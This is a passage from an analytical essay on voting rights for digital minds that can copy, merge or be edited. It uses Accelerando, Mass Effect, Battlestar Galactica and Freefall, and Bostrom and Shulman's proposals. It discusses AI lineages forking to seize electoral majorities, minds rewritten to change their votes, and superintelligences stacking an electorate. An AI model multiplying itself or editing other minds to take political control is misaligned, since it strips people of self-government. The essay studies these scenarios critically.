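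The law could take into account how the forks actually vote. Statisticians face a similar problem when they survey several people from one household. Their answers tend to agree, so they provide less information than the same number of answers from strangers. To allow for this, statisticians calculate an effective number of independent people. If *k* people have an average correlation of *r* between their answers, the effective number is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). A correlation of 1 means that they always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than by chance. For Bexley and her 2,000 copies, the formula gives these totals.

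| Correlation between members' votes | Votes for the lineage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0 | 2,001 |

The formula works at the extremes, since identical forks count once and fully independent ones count separately, but it is very severe in between. Most people would think that forks whose votes had a correlation of only 0.01 were making up their own minds, yet those forks would lose 95 percent of their votes. If the island's 1,000 humans had the same slight tendency to agree, the formula would give them 91 votes in total, fewer than Bexley's lineage.

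Democracies do not take votes away from married couples or party members for agreeing with each other. The island would need a reason to treat forks differently, and the best one is that Bexley produced their agreement by herself, in an afternoon. This reason applies to a thousand forks made for an election, but hardly to two who have lived apart for ten years and happen to support the same party.

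The formula is also easy to game. Bexley's forks could vote at random on park benches and street names, which would make them look independent, and then vote as a bloc on the budget. To calculate the correlation, officials would have to know how each fork had voted, so the lineage would lose the secret ballot.

Examining the forks' minds directly would avoid that problem but create another. In discussing whether an AI should have to prove that it is sentient, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that it would be deeply disrespectful to examine a prospective fellow citizen's psychology in detail before letting her vote. Having to take such a test would be an insult even if nearly every human could pass it. The same objection applies to testing how far a fork's mind has drifted from her original's, and the test would be especially galling for a fork who had lived in the town for ten years and paid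 her taxes.

That leaves time as the least intrusive measure. Each fork's share of a vote could grow steadily until she had a full vote after eighteen years. Bexley's 2,000 copies would then give her lineage a majority on the island after about nine years, so gradual votes still need a limit on copying, as a waiting period does. But by then it would no longer be clear that anybody had cheated, because 2,000 adults who have lived and worked on an island for nine years have a fairly good claim to help govern it.

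### Voting through agents

In some fiction, software votes on citizens' behalf. *Cyberdemocracy in action*, a guide to high-tech democracies in the Orion's Arm setting, describes some societies where people become participating citizens by installing a hive of political "vots". These programs are not persons, but they model their citizen's psychology in enough detail to petition, debate and vote just as she would. They can handle thousands of petitions a second, so every citizen can have a say on everything without attending meetings.

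According to the guide, one drawback is that people who leave all their politics to software may miss experiences that would have changed their opinions. Some societies therefore instruct this software, the vots, to send citizens an urgent summary when it finds something that might challenge their views. This remedy is imperfect because a vot modeled on a citizen's past self has to recognize what would change that citizen's mind.

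*Battlestar Galactica* shows another form of this weakness. The other Cylons could have predicted the Eights' vote quite confidently from their past behaviour, but a program that cast Boomer's vote based on her own past, or on the other Eights, might easily have voted the wrong way.

*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a digital proxy that learns a person's political preferences, follows every issue on the ballot and votes in real time. Schneier and Sanders think such a proxy is quickly becoming technically feasible, and that AI could make government more responsive if people do not let it weaken their democratic instincts.

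Neither kind of software determines how many votes a lineage should have. If every instance of Bexley installs her own vots, her lineage has 66 percent of the votes on the island, just as it did when the forks had to go to a polling station. Automatic voting makes cheating easier, because a fork running at a hundredth of normal speed might barely have time to read a ballot paper, but her vots can vote at full speed on every petition.

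The guide opens with a short story about a habitat where software called the Consensus models every citizen, including their private thoughts, and picks the option with the most agreement. For fifteen hundred years hardly anyone objects. Then agreement starts to break down, and citizens are ordered to debate whether parks should be peaceful or playful. Anyone who refuses faces public condemnation, and repeated refusals can lead to exile. If Bexley moved there with 2,000 copies and the Consensus counted each of them, the habitat could end up with many ferry-themed parks.

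Other societies in Orion's Arm give more votes to citizens whose past statements on a subject have turned out to be true. Nobody has less than one vote, so weighting by track record cannot undo the effect of copying, and it could make the effect much worse. Suppose Bexley's record on public finance has earned her 20 votes on the budget, and the other islanders have one each. If her forks inherit that record, she and her forks have 40,020 of the 41,029 votes, or 98 percent, compared with 67 percent if each fork starts with one vote.

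A lineage could also make some of its copies look like experts. Before the budget comes out, half of its 2,000 copies predict a surplus and the other half a deficit. The copies that were right then divide their predictions the same way on the next question. After ten questions with two possible answers, about two copies will have a perfect record, although neither knows anything about budgets. If forks inherit their maker's voting weight, those two can then copy themselves, and each new copy will have the same high weight.

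Copying has a more constructive use in a government of "scionators", which are copies that citizens donate to govern on their behalf. A citizen can talk to her scionator whenever she likes, and regular merges keep it up to date with her views. In some places, the rules limit how much say scionators have on local issues if their citizens live far away, so that these copies cannot dominate local decisions. Scionators may also duplicate themselves to work on several problems at once.

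This is an appealing answer to the familiar criticism that politicians do not know how their voters live. Bexley's representative would remember the deckhands' complaint because she helped write it. But if every citizen donates one scionator, the law still has to specify whether 2,001 Bexleys may send 2,001 scionators. The guide concedes that citizenship is particularly hard to define for distributed minds, copies and hive minds, and leaves each society to decide for itself.

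In Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes* (2005), Livia Kodaly leaves her home on an artificial ringworld for the Archipelago, where people live in virtual realities that try to fulfil their deepest wishes. According to a review in the online magazine Bewildering Stories, the Archipelago's "votes" are aggregate personalities that form naturally to look after a group's interests. The travellers meet some of these votes, along with someone called the Government, according to a review in Strange Horizons.

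Such a vote belongs to an interest that people share, so it need not matter how many of them are copies. If each aggregate counted once, Bexley's lineage would join everybody else who wanted better ferries in a single personality, and making more forks would add no influence. But a cheat could divide her interests more finely, with one group of forks for more ferries on Mondays and another for more on Tuesdays. If an aggregate counted for more when it had more members, 2,001 Bexleys would again have the influence of 2,001 people. Counting interests equally would also disadvantage humans with a popular cause, since a thousand people who needed clean water would have no more say than three who collected stamps.

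### Counting persons who can split and merge

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a problem arises before anyone chooses a counting rule, because "one person, one vote" assumes that persons can be counted. Election officials can ignore philosophical disputes about what makes a human the same person over time, because each citizen has one more or less continuous body and cannot be in two places at once. An artificial person, however, might copy itself, merge with its copies or with other systems, and restore itself from an earlier state. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains, so they ask instead how many votes it should have, but do not offer a number.

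Even the seemingly simple rule of one vote per instance runs into this difficulty. Suppose the hospital runs Bexley on two computers at once so that one can carry on if the other fails. Both receive the same information at the same moment and produce the same thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If they are right, there may be twice as much of Bexley at the hospital, but she still has only one opinion about ferries. Giving her two votes seems absurd. If she gets only one, the officials are no longer counting running copies and need another way to decide when there are two Bexleys.

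Weighting votes by speed avoids having to count persons by measuring computation instead, so its supporters cannot claim that it treats persons equally. It also needs a standard for normal speed, which is easy to set for an upload of a human brain but much harder for an AI that was never like a human.

Dividing votes among copies works better. If the total stays constant, officials only need to know how many votes they have issued and who holds them, which they can record as a company records its shares. They do not need to know how many persons a lineage contains. Bexley can split as often as she likes, and the votes on the register will still add up to 1,010.

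This result does not hold if minds can merge. If merged minds keep all their votes, and 506 islanders upload themselves and combine, a single mind will hold a majority and can rule the island. If a merged mind has only one vote, the same islanders lose 505 votes by merging, so they will probably wait until after the election. That rule also punishes people for a change they may regard as no different from marriage. A cap on the votes of any one mind would help, but officials would have to decide whether 506 closely linked islanders were one mind or 506.

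Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could also object to the register. In their view, a person's claims on society do not depend on anybody's permission. If the hospital Bexley is a person, she has a claim to political equality, and half a vote does not satisfy it just because the votes add up correctly. Officials can use the register to hold an orderly election, but not to determine whether each voter has received what she is owed.

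The practical difficulty may be worse than the philosophical one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that Rawls expected people to accept fair rules partly because they are roughly equal in power and need one another's cooperation. Digital minds that can multiply until they run out of computers may not need anyone else's cooperation. One vote per lineage leaves two thirds of the island's population with 0.1 percent of the votes, and the result stands only while the 2,001 Bexleys prefer losing an election to fighting. In Battlestar Galactica, Natalie's faction turned to force after losing by a single Cylon's vote, and sent for the Centurions.

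One possibility Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise is that humans and artificial persons might live as two groups under separate constitutions, with agreed points of contact between them. The island could try a modest version by giving each group its own assembly and requiring both to approve any new law. Bexley could not take over the humans' assembly, however many copies she made. But if every instance voted in the other assembly, her lineage would have 2,001 of its 2,010 votes, and the nine other AIs would have no protection from her. Uploads would be difficult to place in either assembly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether humans and artificial persons could choose to live under each other's constitutions. If the island let artificial persons do this, Bexley could send 1,001 of her copies to join the humans and have a majority in both assemblies.

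## Building or editing minds to secure their votes

Bexley could also win on the island without making any copies. Suppose the 1,010 voters reject her plan for a bigger ferry by 600 to 410. To reverse the result, she would need 191 new voters on her side but only 96 converts, because each convert adds a vote to her side and takes one from the other. A quota on births, a price on citizenship or a rule that forks share a vote would not stop her from editing the minds of 96 opponents to make them fond of ferries, because the number of votes on the register would still be 1,010.

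Bostrom and Shulman warn about minds, whether new or copied, that "reliably support any cause", and they expect that someone could also reprogram the goals of existing digital minds. Humans may also be vulnerable, since powerful AIs might persuade them very easily and new neurological technology might control their motives directly.

Loyalty of this kind could last much longer than an ordinary fork's. Bexley's forks drift apart partly because each wants things for herself, such as her own savings. But some goals are "non-indexical", meaning they don't refer to whoever has them, and copies of a mind with only such goals all want the same thing. A thousand clerks who want the island to have more ferries, no matter who owns them, have little to quarrel over. Waiting periods and votes that grow with age work better if forks become more independent over time, but these clerks might vote the same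 way after eighteen years as on their first day.

A total ban on editing would also prevent people from using it to break an addiction or to make sure they kept a promise. But an edit can be hard to undo, because someone who takes on a new loyalty may then refuse, out of that loyalty, to have it removed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a saved earlier state of a digital mind could watch what an edit does and then approve or veto it.

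### The geth and the heretics

In the video game *Mass Effect 2* (2010), the player decides whether to edit an entire political faction. The geth are a people made of software programs that can move between robot bodies. One program alone is about as clever as an animal, but programs think better together, and they try to settle questions by consensus. Legion, a robot who joins the player's character, Commander Shepard, houses 1,183 programs.

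Some geth have chosen to follow Sovereign, one of a race of giant machines called Reapers that want to destroy advanced organic life. The other geth call these followers heretics. According to Gamicus' *Geth*, which reproduces the game's encyclopedia entry, the majority let the heretics leave, and the heretics may amount to only 5 percent of mainstream geth society.

A minority as small as the geth heretics rarely matters under majority rule. Under consensus it can block everything, so the majority has much more reason to remove or convert its dissenters. The geth had resolved their disagreement peacefully by letting the heretics leave. That solution fails when the heretics adapt a Reaper virus that would make all the other geth agree with them. The heretics would have had to multiply about twentyfold to match the other geth in numbers, but the virus would convert all the others at once.

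When Shepard asks how the virus works, Legion explains that a calculation with a result of 1.33382 will return 1.33381 instead. This changes every higher process that depends on the calculation, and Legion says, "We will reach different conclusions." The virus alters the result by less than 0.001 percent and doesn't force the geth to obey. An infected geth would reason as carefully as before and sincerely believe its conclusions.

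Legion first plans to destroy the heretics' station, but once aboard it tells Shepard that it could alter the virus to bring the heretics back. According to Mass Effect Wiki, 573 of Legion's 1,183 programs support rewriting the heretics and 571 support destroying them. The wiki suggests that the other 39 may be simpler programs that take no part in such decisions, or that they may be undecided or abstaining.

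Rewriting therefore has a majority of the votes cast, but neither side has the 592 votes needed for a majority of all 1,183 programs, and the geth are far from a consensus. If one program had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie. Legion leaves the decision to Shepard, a human who has fought the heretics but has no vote among the geth. In *Mass Effect 3* (2012), if Legion has died, the geth program that replaces it cannot understand why Legion let an organic being choose.

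Shamus (2015), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 21*, calls the choice between rewriting and destroying the heretic geth the most interesting question in the series. Players can ask which outcome is best for the galaxy, or whether they themselves would rather die or be altered. He considers the argument that the heretics built the rewriting weapon first, so using it on them might teach the geth not to use it. It might also teach the geth to settle arguments by "brainwashing-via-hotfix" instead of dialogue. The game awards compassion points for rewriting the heretics and ruthlessness points for destroying them, which he finds much too crude.

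The case for rewriting the heretics depends a lot on how they came to disagree. In an earlier post, *Spoiler Warning S4E48* (2011), Shamus first wanted to know whether Sovereign had hacked them or they had reached their own conclusion, and he thought they had reached their own. If Sovereign hacked them, rewriting might be a repair. According to the encyclopedia entry, the split is evidence that individual geth have more free will than anyone had suspected. But Shamus later wondered how the geth could differ at all, since they seem to share the same hardware, priorities and experiences. On those assumptions, he argued, a disagreement is a software bug. That reasoning is dangerous in an electorate, because it lets whichever side controls the repairs treat the other as broken.

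Consulting a heretic's backup would not settle the matter, because whoever chose the backup would in effect choose the answer. A backup from the day before the rewriting would presumably veto it, while one from before Sovereign arrived might approve.

After rejoining the geth, the rewritten heretics could influence later decisions in two ways. If the geth counted votes, and every 100 loyal programs gained five converts who voted together, the converts would decide any question on which the loyal programs split more closely than 52.5 to 47.5. Legion's own split was far closer. The converts also bring their memories, which Mass Effect Wiki notes might cause trouble when the loyal geth absorb them. The loyal geth would then remember what it was like to follow Sovereign, and a few might begin to find this appealing.

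The sequel mostly treats the converts as soldiers. The geth fleet is worth 450 points to Shepard's war effort if the heretics were rewritten and 150 if they were destroyed, while the quarians, who created the geth, lose or gain the same amount in the opposite direction. Destroying the heretics makes peace between the two peoples somewhat easier to reach. Whichever option Shepard picked, the quarians later attack the geth, and the geth majority accepts Reaper control to survive, giving up its free will to the machines that the heretics had chosen to follow.

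### What an edited fork's consent is worth

In Eclipse Phase, people use psychosurgery, the game's term for operating directly on a mind, to make their forks accept deletion or merging. The game describes this as standard practice, but many forks still hesitate when the time comes and plead with their originals to let them live. Others run away, and an underground railroad helps them reach the outer Solar System. Critics in the setting call deletion murder and say that making a complete person serve her original's plans is slavery.

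Suppose a thousand people edit their forks to accept deletion, and 950 of the forks accept it calmly while 50 beg for their lives. The calm of the 950 is almost no evidence about whether deletion is bad for them, because the edit would have produced it either way. The 50 are better evidence, despite being far fewer, because their reactions still depended on what they thought.

Bexley might honestly defend the surgery if she believes that merging is not death, since the fork's memories survive in her. She might want it only to prevent panic, like a patient who takes a sedative before an operation. But the patient chooses the operation before taking the sedative. If Bexley orders the surgery before she starts the fork, only she has agreed to it, and she will still be alive on Thursday. The defence is weaker still for deletion, which leaves no memories behind.

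Anyone who can remove a fork's fear of death can presumably change her politics too. An original on Venus who needed 100,000 loyal citizens for a council seat could then edit them to stay loyal after they left home.

Bostrom and Shulman do not trust engineered consent. They think makers should design minds that are likely to approve of having been created, but should not make minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. The second condition matters because a skilled engineer can always design a mind that approves.

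### Boomer's vote

When Boomer broke with the other Eights to support lobotomizing the Raiders, Natalie accused the One, a model known as Cavil, of having influenced her. A deleted scene shows that Boomer and one of the Cavils were lovers. According to Battlestar Wiki, the broadcast episode only hints at this, in a scene where she dances or exercises naked in front of him. Boomer had also changed her position on the Raiders. Cavil calls them "tools not pets", and she had cryptically said the opposite in an earlier episode.

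Love often changes how people vote, and no democracy disqualifies a voter for being influenced by a partner. Natalie's accusation is more serious among software minds, because Boomer would probably look the same from outside whether Cavil had persuaded her over several months or edited her in a minute. Once editing is possible, the losers of any close vote can claim that somebody tampered with voters on the winning side, and it would be hard to prove them wrong without searching those voters' minds.

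Natalie's side also edited minds when it gave the Centurions the ability to reason. This helped her as much as the lobotomies would have helped Cavil, but it was also a risk, because the Centurions could now reach any conclusion, including that they should shoot her, while the lobotomies would leave the Raiders with only one possible answer. A law on editing could therefore treat a change that fixes a voter's answer more strictly than one that gives her more answers to choose from.

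### A majority built to protect humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose using engineered loyalty to protect humans. Digital minds would form a contented supermajority that keeps its bargain with humanity. They would uphold humans' rights and property, and would design the next generation of minds to do the same.

Minds must pass their loyalty on to their successors, because digital history could move very quickly. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions kept their usual frequency in a society running at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. With a revolution every fifty years and a society running a thousand times faster, one would arrive about every eighteen days. Small failures to pass on loyalty would also add up. If every mind started out loyal but only 99 percent of each generation's successors inherited that loyalty, the loyal share would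 fall to half after about 69 generations. That would take roughly 1,700 years for humans, but less than six for minds replaced every month.

Humans might need fewer allies if changing the constitution took two thirds of the vote. In the invented country with the basic income, the 100 million humans could block a change in year 18 if about 21 million digital citizens, or 8 percent of the digital population, voted with them. By year 25 they would need 11 billion, or about a third of the digital population. The two-thirds rule would protect only what the constitution covers, and only while the losing side obeyed it.

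Shulman and Bostrom defend the outcome as a practical compromise for people who are unsure what morality requires and want to avoid conflict. The digital minds' own support strengthens the case. But Shulman and Bostrom also raise the procedural question of whether it is wrong to engineer preferences specifically to obtain that support.

They test the idea of building minds to hold particular views by imagining the same thing done to human children. All cultures try to pass on values, including respect for parents and existing institutions, through education, conversation and scolding. A plan to instil particular attitudes by genetically engineering sperm and eggs would be more controversial, even if safe and equally available to everyone. Children can and often do argue with a lecture, but the genetic method takes effect before the child exists.

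Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies, without claiming to settle the question. Human reproduction has a natural default that parents can accept, but a programmer may have none. Somebody has to choose what a digital mind will want, so it may be reasonable to choose wants that have good consequences. These replies are fair, but having to choose doesn't justify every choice. A trustee who must invest a client's money somewhere still may not put it all into his own company, and humans who design voters to protect human property are in a similar position. The designers could instead give the new minds a general sense of fairness and accept the risk of losing the vote.

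The other reply is about inner conflict. An engineered human might keep deeper desires that clashed with the added one, and might feel terrible guilt about disappointing her parents. Engineers might be able to build digital minds that are more unified, or add respect for humans with so "light" a touch that it never interferes with a mind's other activities. This would spare the minds distress, but a preference that light might also give way as soon as acting on it meant giving up a lot. It could probably protect a human share of 0.01 percent, but if humans had kept 10 percent of everything, the digital majority would have far more to gain by abandoning it.

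The proposal still looks much better than what happens to forks in Eclipse Phase, because its minds would live well. Its contented citizens would have a great deal and agree to give up a little of it, whereas an edited fork agrees to die. This difference in welfare would remain even if nobody had asked for their consent.

Timing also matters. If humans had already lost their majority and built 500 million friendly voters to win it back, they would be doing what Robo-Elon did with his duplicates. If the friendly minds came first, there would be no digital opponents to outvote, although any dissenting mind created later would be born into a permanent minority. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them. They also note that exact copies of committed minds could enforce minority rights, tyranny or the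 renunciation of war equally well.

### The arrangement from the minds' side

None of these three stories shows a contented majority that protects the people who made it. *Mass Effect 2* comes close to the edited minds' point of view when Legion looks at the servers that hold the heretics' memories and asks, "Why can we no longer understand each other?" But Legion is thinking about editing others, and the player never hears a rewritten heretic talk about the change.

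The Cylons know they were designed not to think about the lost Final Five. Cavil argues that the original programmers must have had their reasons, and he warns that breaking the restriction would bring disaster. Natalie wants to find the Five and learn where the Cylons came from. Minds under the same built-in limit can therefore disagree about whether to keep it. Neither side is content, though, and the limit has nothing to do with human rights.

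A story about Shulman and Bostrom's proposal might follow one of its voters on the evening before a referendum on the human share. She has a good life and plans to vote yes, but she has read in her design documents that her makers wanted her to vote that way. She reviews the arguments and still finds them convincing, but she would find them convincing even if they were bad. An edited mind could ask a saved earlier self for a second opinion, but she was designed this way from the start and has no earlier self to ask.

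## Stories in which artificial minds become the majority

### An election on Saturn

A faction can win an election without editing anyone's mind if enough sympathetic voters arrive before polling day. In "Elector", a chapter of *Accelerando*, Stross describes an election in settlements floating in Saturn's clouds. Refugees are moving there because the Vile Offspring, a generation of superhuman intelligences, are dismantling the inner planets and turning them into computers. Amber, a candidate for the assembly, expects the Offspring to come for Saturn too, so she wants a state of emergency and an all-out effort to build a starship.

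Amber's election agent, Annette, divides the voters into two groups. Those who have lived through decades of media manipulation are immune to it. The others are "resimulated" people from earlier centuries, who are timid and might warm to a candidate in conservative clothes. Amber orders about eight outfits, with enough variations that only a few thousand voters will see each one.

The resimulated are well-documented people from history whom the Vile Offspring reconstruct, for reasons nobody knows, from their writings and the genes of their relatives' descendants. The Offspring run each reconstruction through a life and then transmit it to Saturn, where charities supply a body. The new arrivals remember being Victorians or archbishops, though their memories have suspicious gaps.

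Under Saturn's laws, a resimulated person has no claim to the original's property but can become a citizen by asking the city, usually within four hours. Not asking is risky, because the ability to request citizenship is one of the legal tests for having a mind. Citizenship has no price, unlike in the Eldraeverse, and no waiting period.

The main parties agree that people will eventually have to leave Saturn. Amber's party, the accelerationistas, wants to upload everyone and set off for another star. The conservatives want to stay as long as possible and then move gradually to small habitats at the edge of the solar system. Amber's father, Manfred, dislikes both plans. He also doubts that elections still make sense, because he finds the assumption that everyone matters equally "frighteningly obsolescent".

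By his count, Saturn has 6 million people. Amber says about a thousand immigrants arrive each day and expects eighty an hour by the election. Rita, a new member of her team, suggests that the Offspring are trying to rig the result by bringing in voters. At a later meeting, Manfred announces that resimulated people are now arriving at about one a second, and that the rate could jump by the same factor again.

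| Rate of arrival | People per day | Time to match 6 million residents |
|---|---|---|
| Amber's current figure | 1,000 | 16 years |
| Her forecast for the election | 1,920 | Almost 9 years |
| The rate Manfred reports | 86,400 | 69 days |
| Another jump as large as the one from 1,000 to 86,400 | 7.5 million | 19 hours |

Amber worries that if her party starts campaigning too early, a quarter of the electorate won't know what the vote is about. At the rate she forecasts, newcomers would need nearly three years to make up a quarter of the voters, but at one a second they need 23 days.

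Someone at the meeting asks why Saturn doesn't store the newcomers as data. Amber replies that this would break the social contract. Saturn would next deny the resimulated a vote and move toward institutional inequality. Her society rests on the idea that less capable minds deserve consideration, and everyone on Saturn is less capable than the Offspring.

This is a strong argument against permanent storage. A short delay would be easier to defend, since someone in storage doesn't experience the wait. But the people deciding when to wake the newcomers would be the ones whose votes the newcomers would dilute, and they might keep finding reasons to wait. Nobody at the meeting suggests the milder option of closing the electoral roll before the vote. If it closed thirty days before, the roughly 2.6 million people who arrived after that, at one a second, would have homes and legal protection at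 once but couldn't vote until the next election.

### Six million Ambers

The campaign lasts about three minutes. Amber sends out roughly six million "ghosts", which are forks of herself, each tailored to the voters it will meet. Other candidates send even more. About six of Amber's ghosts decide they have become separate people and register as citizens, two defect to the other side, and one elopes with a swarm of honeybees.

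Stross treats this as a joke, but it is a huge gap in the electoral law. Saturn's leaders have been worrying about one immigrant a second, and a single candidate has just created as many people as live on the planet. Any ghost who feels different enough can apparently become a citizen. Voting takes about eleven hours and registration usually takes four, so millions of Ambers might have been able to register before voting closed. Her rivals could have done the same. In the novel, ghosts usually merge back into their originals, so custom may keep them off the roll, but no character connects that custom with elections. *Accelerando* addresses the problem of mass-produced voters from outside but not the problem of candidates who copy themselves.

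The conservatives win easily. The new parliament is a single group mind built from the winners' beliefs, and its influence could last about nineteen months. Unlike in an ordinary parliament, the losing side has no seats from which to object.

Rita attributes the conservatives' victory to the makeup of the population. She says about 80 percent are either resimulated people or old-timers from Earth. Because she gives one figure for both groups, it isn't clear that the resimulated decided the election. If everyone in both groups voted conservative and everyone else voted for Amber's party, the conservatives would still have won without the resimulated as long as the old-timers outnumbered the remaining 20 percent. On that assumption, the resimulated changed the result only if they made up more than 60 percent of the population, and Stross never gives their share.

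Sirhan, Amber's son, wonders whether the Offspring sent voters to stop Saturn from diverting resources away from the Offspring. Some evidence supports this. Amber's team has found crude tampering in the minds of some refugees, and Annette has warned that an attack might come as a perverse election result. But Amber suggests that the Offspring may produce resimulated people automatically, without noticing or caring what happens to them. Stross leaves the question open.

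The voters also lacked information they needed. Amber's team kept its evidence of tampering in a hidden layer of the campaign's files. It was also discussing another escape plan, in which an uploaded lobster would carry stored copies of people out of the solar system in its starship. The voters' caution was partly excusable, because they had been alive for a few weeks and their rulers were hiding evidence from them.

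Sirhan expects those who believe in the danger to leave anyway, because the lobster's ship doesn't need a whole planet's energy. Rita remarks that "Democracy is a bad fit for lifeboats", but she is uneasy about the people they will leave behind. Amber's party was right about the danger, and the vote mattered most to those who had no other way out. When the next chapter opens generations later, the solar system is no longer safe for anyone with a biological body, and the surviving humans live around dim stars far away.

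### Parties that copy their own voters

In the Eldraeverse, more than a few parties outside the Empire have duplicated their own voters to win elections. Young calls this a "terrible and unsustainable plan" that "never ends well".

He says nothing more about it, and in his comment to a reader he names no party and describes no election. Without a plotted story, readers cannot check how the plan fails, but simple arithmetic suggests one way it could.

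Suppose the Ferry Party has 450 voters and the Bridge Party has 550. The Ferry Party duplicates every supporter once and wins by 900 to 550. Before the next election, the Bridge Party does the same and wins by 1,100 to 900. If the losers double their numbers every time, the electorate doubles every two elections and exceeds a million after twenty. The Bridge Party still has 55 percent of the vote, so neither party has gained anything lasting, but the country has about a thousand times as many people to house. Anyone who belongs to neither party, or who refuses to be copied, now has almost no influence.

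A limit on the size of each lineage would not stop this plan early enough. In the first election, every Ferry voter has just one fork, so no lineage has more than two members, and a law meant to stop someone like Bexley from making thousands of copies would not apply. Making forks share their original's vote would stop the plan immediately.

The forks would probably be less uniform than Bexley's, because they descend from 450 different people who may agree on little besides ferries. But the party chose those people for how they vote. Young does not object to all groups of similar people. He says the Sallantars of Valiár cause no particular trouble because they are clones with separate minds, not forks.

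### Robots who outnumber the colonists

In Mark Stanley's webcomic *Freefall*, robots are already the majority before anyone thinks of giving them rights. According to Stoddard's *Mark Stanley’s Freefall, Chapter 1 explores the rights of robots with humor*, the colony planet Jean has 450 million robots and 40,000 humans. In *Freefall 3*, a readers' forum thread, Kantaki and theangelJean (2023) give a figure of 451 million robots when discussing a later strip. By either count, humans are about 0.009 percent of the population.

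The Libertarian Futurist Society (2014) observed in an earlier review that people on Jean did not regard the robots as enslaved because they did not regard them as people. Florence Ambrose, the spaceship engineer at the centre of the story, is a genetically engineered intelligent wolf and is also legally property.

Robots gain freedom gradually in the comic *Freefall*. In the strips beginning with *Freefall 1461*, as transcribed on Comicslate, characters discuss laws and courts for robots whose owners have died, gone bankrupt or freed them. One character objects that the law has no provision for an AI to own itself, and another replies that laws often change to permit what people are already doing. The larger conflict over robots' rights later reaches the courts and the planet's mayor, who at first opposes those rights.

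The company that owns many of the robots eventually frees them. In Comicslate's *Freefall 2741*, its managers plan to write off the robots' value at 10 percent a year to save on tax. They also consider whether independent robots are safe, and joke that if they have made a mistake, they will have to make human extinction profitable. By *Freefall 3851*, the robots are citizens, and a character suspects that politicians accepted this quickly because they can collect more tax from citizens than from inventory.

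These discussions cover ownership, safety, wages and taxes, but nobody in them asks what would happen if the robots voted. Giving robots equal votes would immediately end human control of Jean. Even if all 40,000 humans voted together, they could change a result only when the robots were split more evenly than about 50.004 percent to 49.996. A limit on building new robots would not help, because robots already far outnumber humans.

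These robots came from factories and had different experiences, so they should disagree more than forks do. Stoddard describes many of them as having flexible minds that make their own decisions. In Comicslate's *Freefall 2961* (2017), a police chief explains that many robots grew up in human families, and that some left home with the children and met new people while their minds were still developing. In Comicslate's *Freefall 2824* (2016), robots are designing a city the size of San Diego, with concert halls and light rail, and hope that three or four hundred humans will move in. They expect to compete with cities that other robots are building. Robots on Jean could easily form rival parties, and humans could reward the better ones by moving to their cities.

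But nearly all of the robots may agree about the issue that matters most to the human minority, because protecting humans is one of their main functions. When some of them learn that a space station is dangerous, one suggests removing the humans and running it entirely with robots. Another character asks how the robots would feel if humans kept them safe and comfortable but never let them contribute to society. The robot admits it would be very unhappy and concludes that humans must be free to endanger themselves. But the conversation changes only one robot's mind. If a referendum were held before the others were persuaded, 450 million well-meaning voters could ban humans from every dangerous job on the planet.

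Obedience could be a bigger danger than kindness. Stoddard mentions a scene in which the mayor is tricked into repeating a direct order to hit her with a pie while five AIs programmed to obey her are in the room. Florence is similarly vulnerable. When she asks the police chief for advice about a relationship with a human, he first asks whether the man can give her direct orders, because that would make her consent doubtful. A robot's vote would be doubtful for the same reason. If some humans could still order robots how to vote, a handful of officials might decide elections.

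### How fast, how united and how well protected

| | *Accelerando* | The Eldraeverse | *Freefall* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the electorate could change | People arrive from outside, at up to one a second | Parties duplicate their own voters before an election | Existing robots would gain the vote |
| What the new voters share | Fear of an unfamiliar world, and perhaps tampering | Support for the party that copied them | A drive to protect humans |
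| What protects the old population | The chance to leave by starship | Nothing that Young mentions | The robots' concern for humans |

None of these societies reserves seats, votes or a veto for its older population. Some of the Saturn settlers escape because they have a ship. Jean's humans depend on the robots continuing to value them, which no constitution guarantees. Shulman and Bostrom hope to design AIs that keep valuing humans in roughly this way.

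The voters on Saturn are probably the least alike, since they come from different centuries and religions, yet most of them seem to back the same side. So a bloc can form without copying if the newcomers share one strong reason to vote the same way. Such a bloc may dissolve sooner than one made of identical forks. The resimulated could learn about the Vile Offspring in a few years, if the Offspring did not act against them first.

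### A wrong, a loss or an ordinary change

Sirhan's suspicion supports the view that the old residents of Saturn were wronged. If the Vile Offspring sent voters to keep the settlers from escaping, that was as much an attack on the election as stuffing the ballot boxes. They would also have wronged the newcomers, whom they created and sent to vote against their own rescue. The parties in the Eldraeverse commit a similar wrong on a smaller scale. In both cases, the blame belongs to those who manufactured the majority, not to the new voters.

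Even if the Offspring had no plan, the result on Saturn could still be a loss. Many settlers had seen what was happening to the inner planets and understood how little time remained, but that knowledge had less influence on the outcome as their share of the vote fell. This is why the result saddens Rita, who also feels sad for the people who voted against her. She had earlier predicted, in ruder words, that the party of idiots would win, but she has a point when she tells Sirhan to stop thinking of these voters as "masses to be manipulated" and when she thinks his family is becoming elitist.

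Amber's defeat may also have been an ordinary political change. Immigration and new generations alter every electorate, and no party has a right to stay in power. Amber was asking an entire planet to give up its resources for a starship, and a candidate with such a radical programme might have lost in any century. She would have lost even without the resimulated voters if there were enough old-timers from Earth.

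*Freefall* offers the best case for treating a robot majority among voters as an ordinary change, because humans were never the majority on Jean except among those the law recognized. When countries gave women the vote, each man's share of power fell by about half, and few people today would say that this wronged men. Giving robots the vote would extend the same principle to workers who keep the planet's economy running. The drop would be much larger, though, with each human's share falling to about 1/11,000 of what it had been.

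A fall that large makes the timing of any protection important, though it doesn't make it fair for 40,000 people to rule 450 million. The company head who freed his robots tells the mayor that they will imitate humans, so "We must behave the way we want them to behave." He adds that if growth forecasts are right, what the colony establishes now will become the rule. He is talking about honest business and government, but the same reasoning applies to a constitution. The humans could propose one that protects every minority, including their right to take dangerous jobs, and they would have a much better chance of shaping it before the robots' first election than after.

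## Who gets income and computing power

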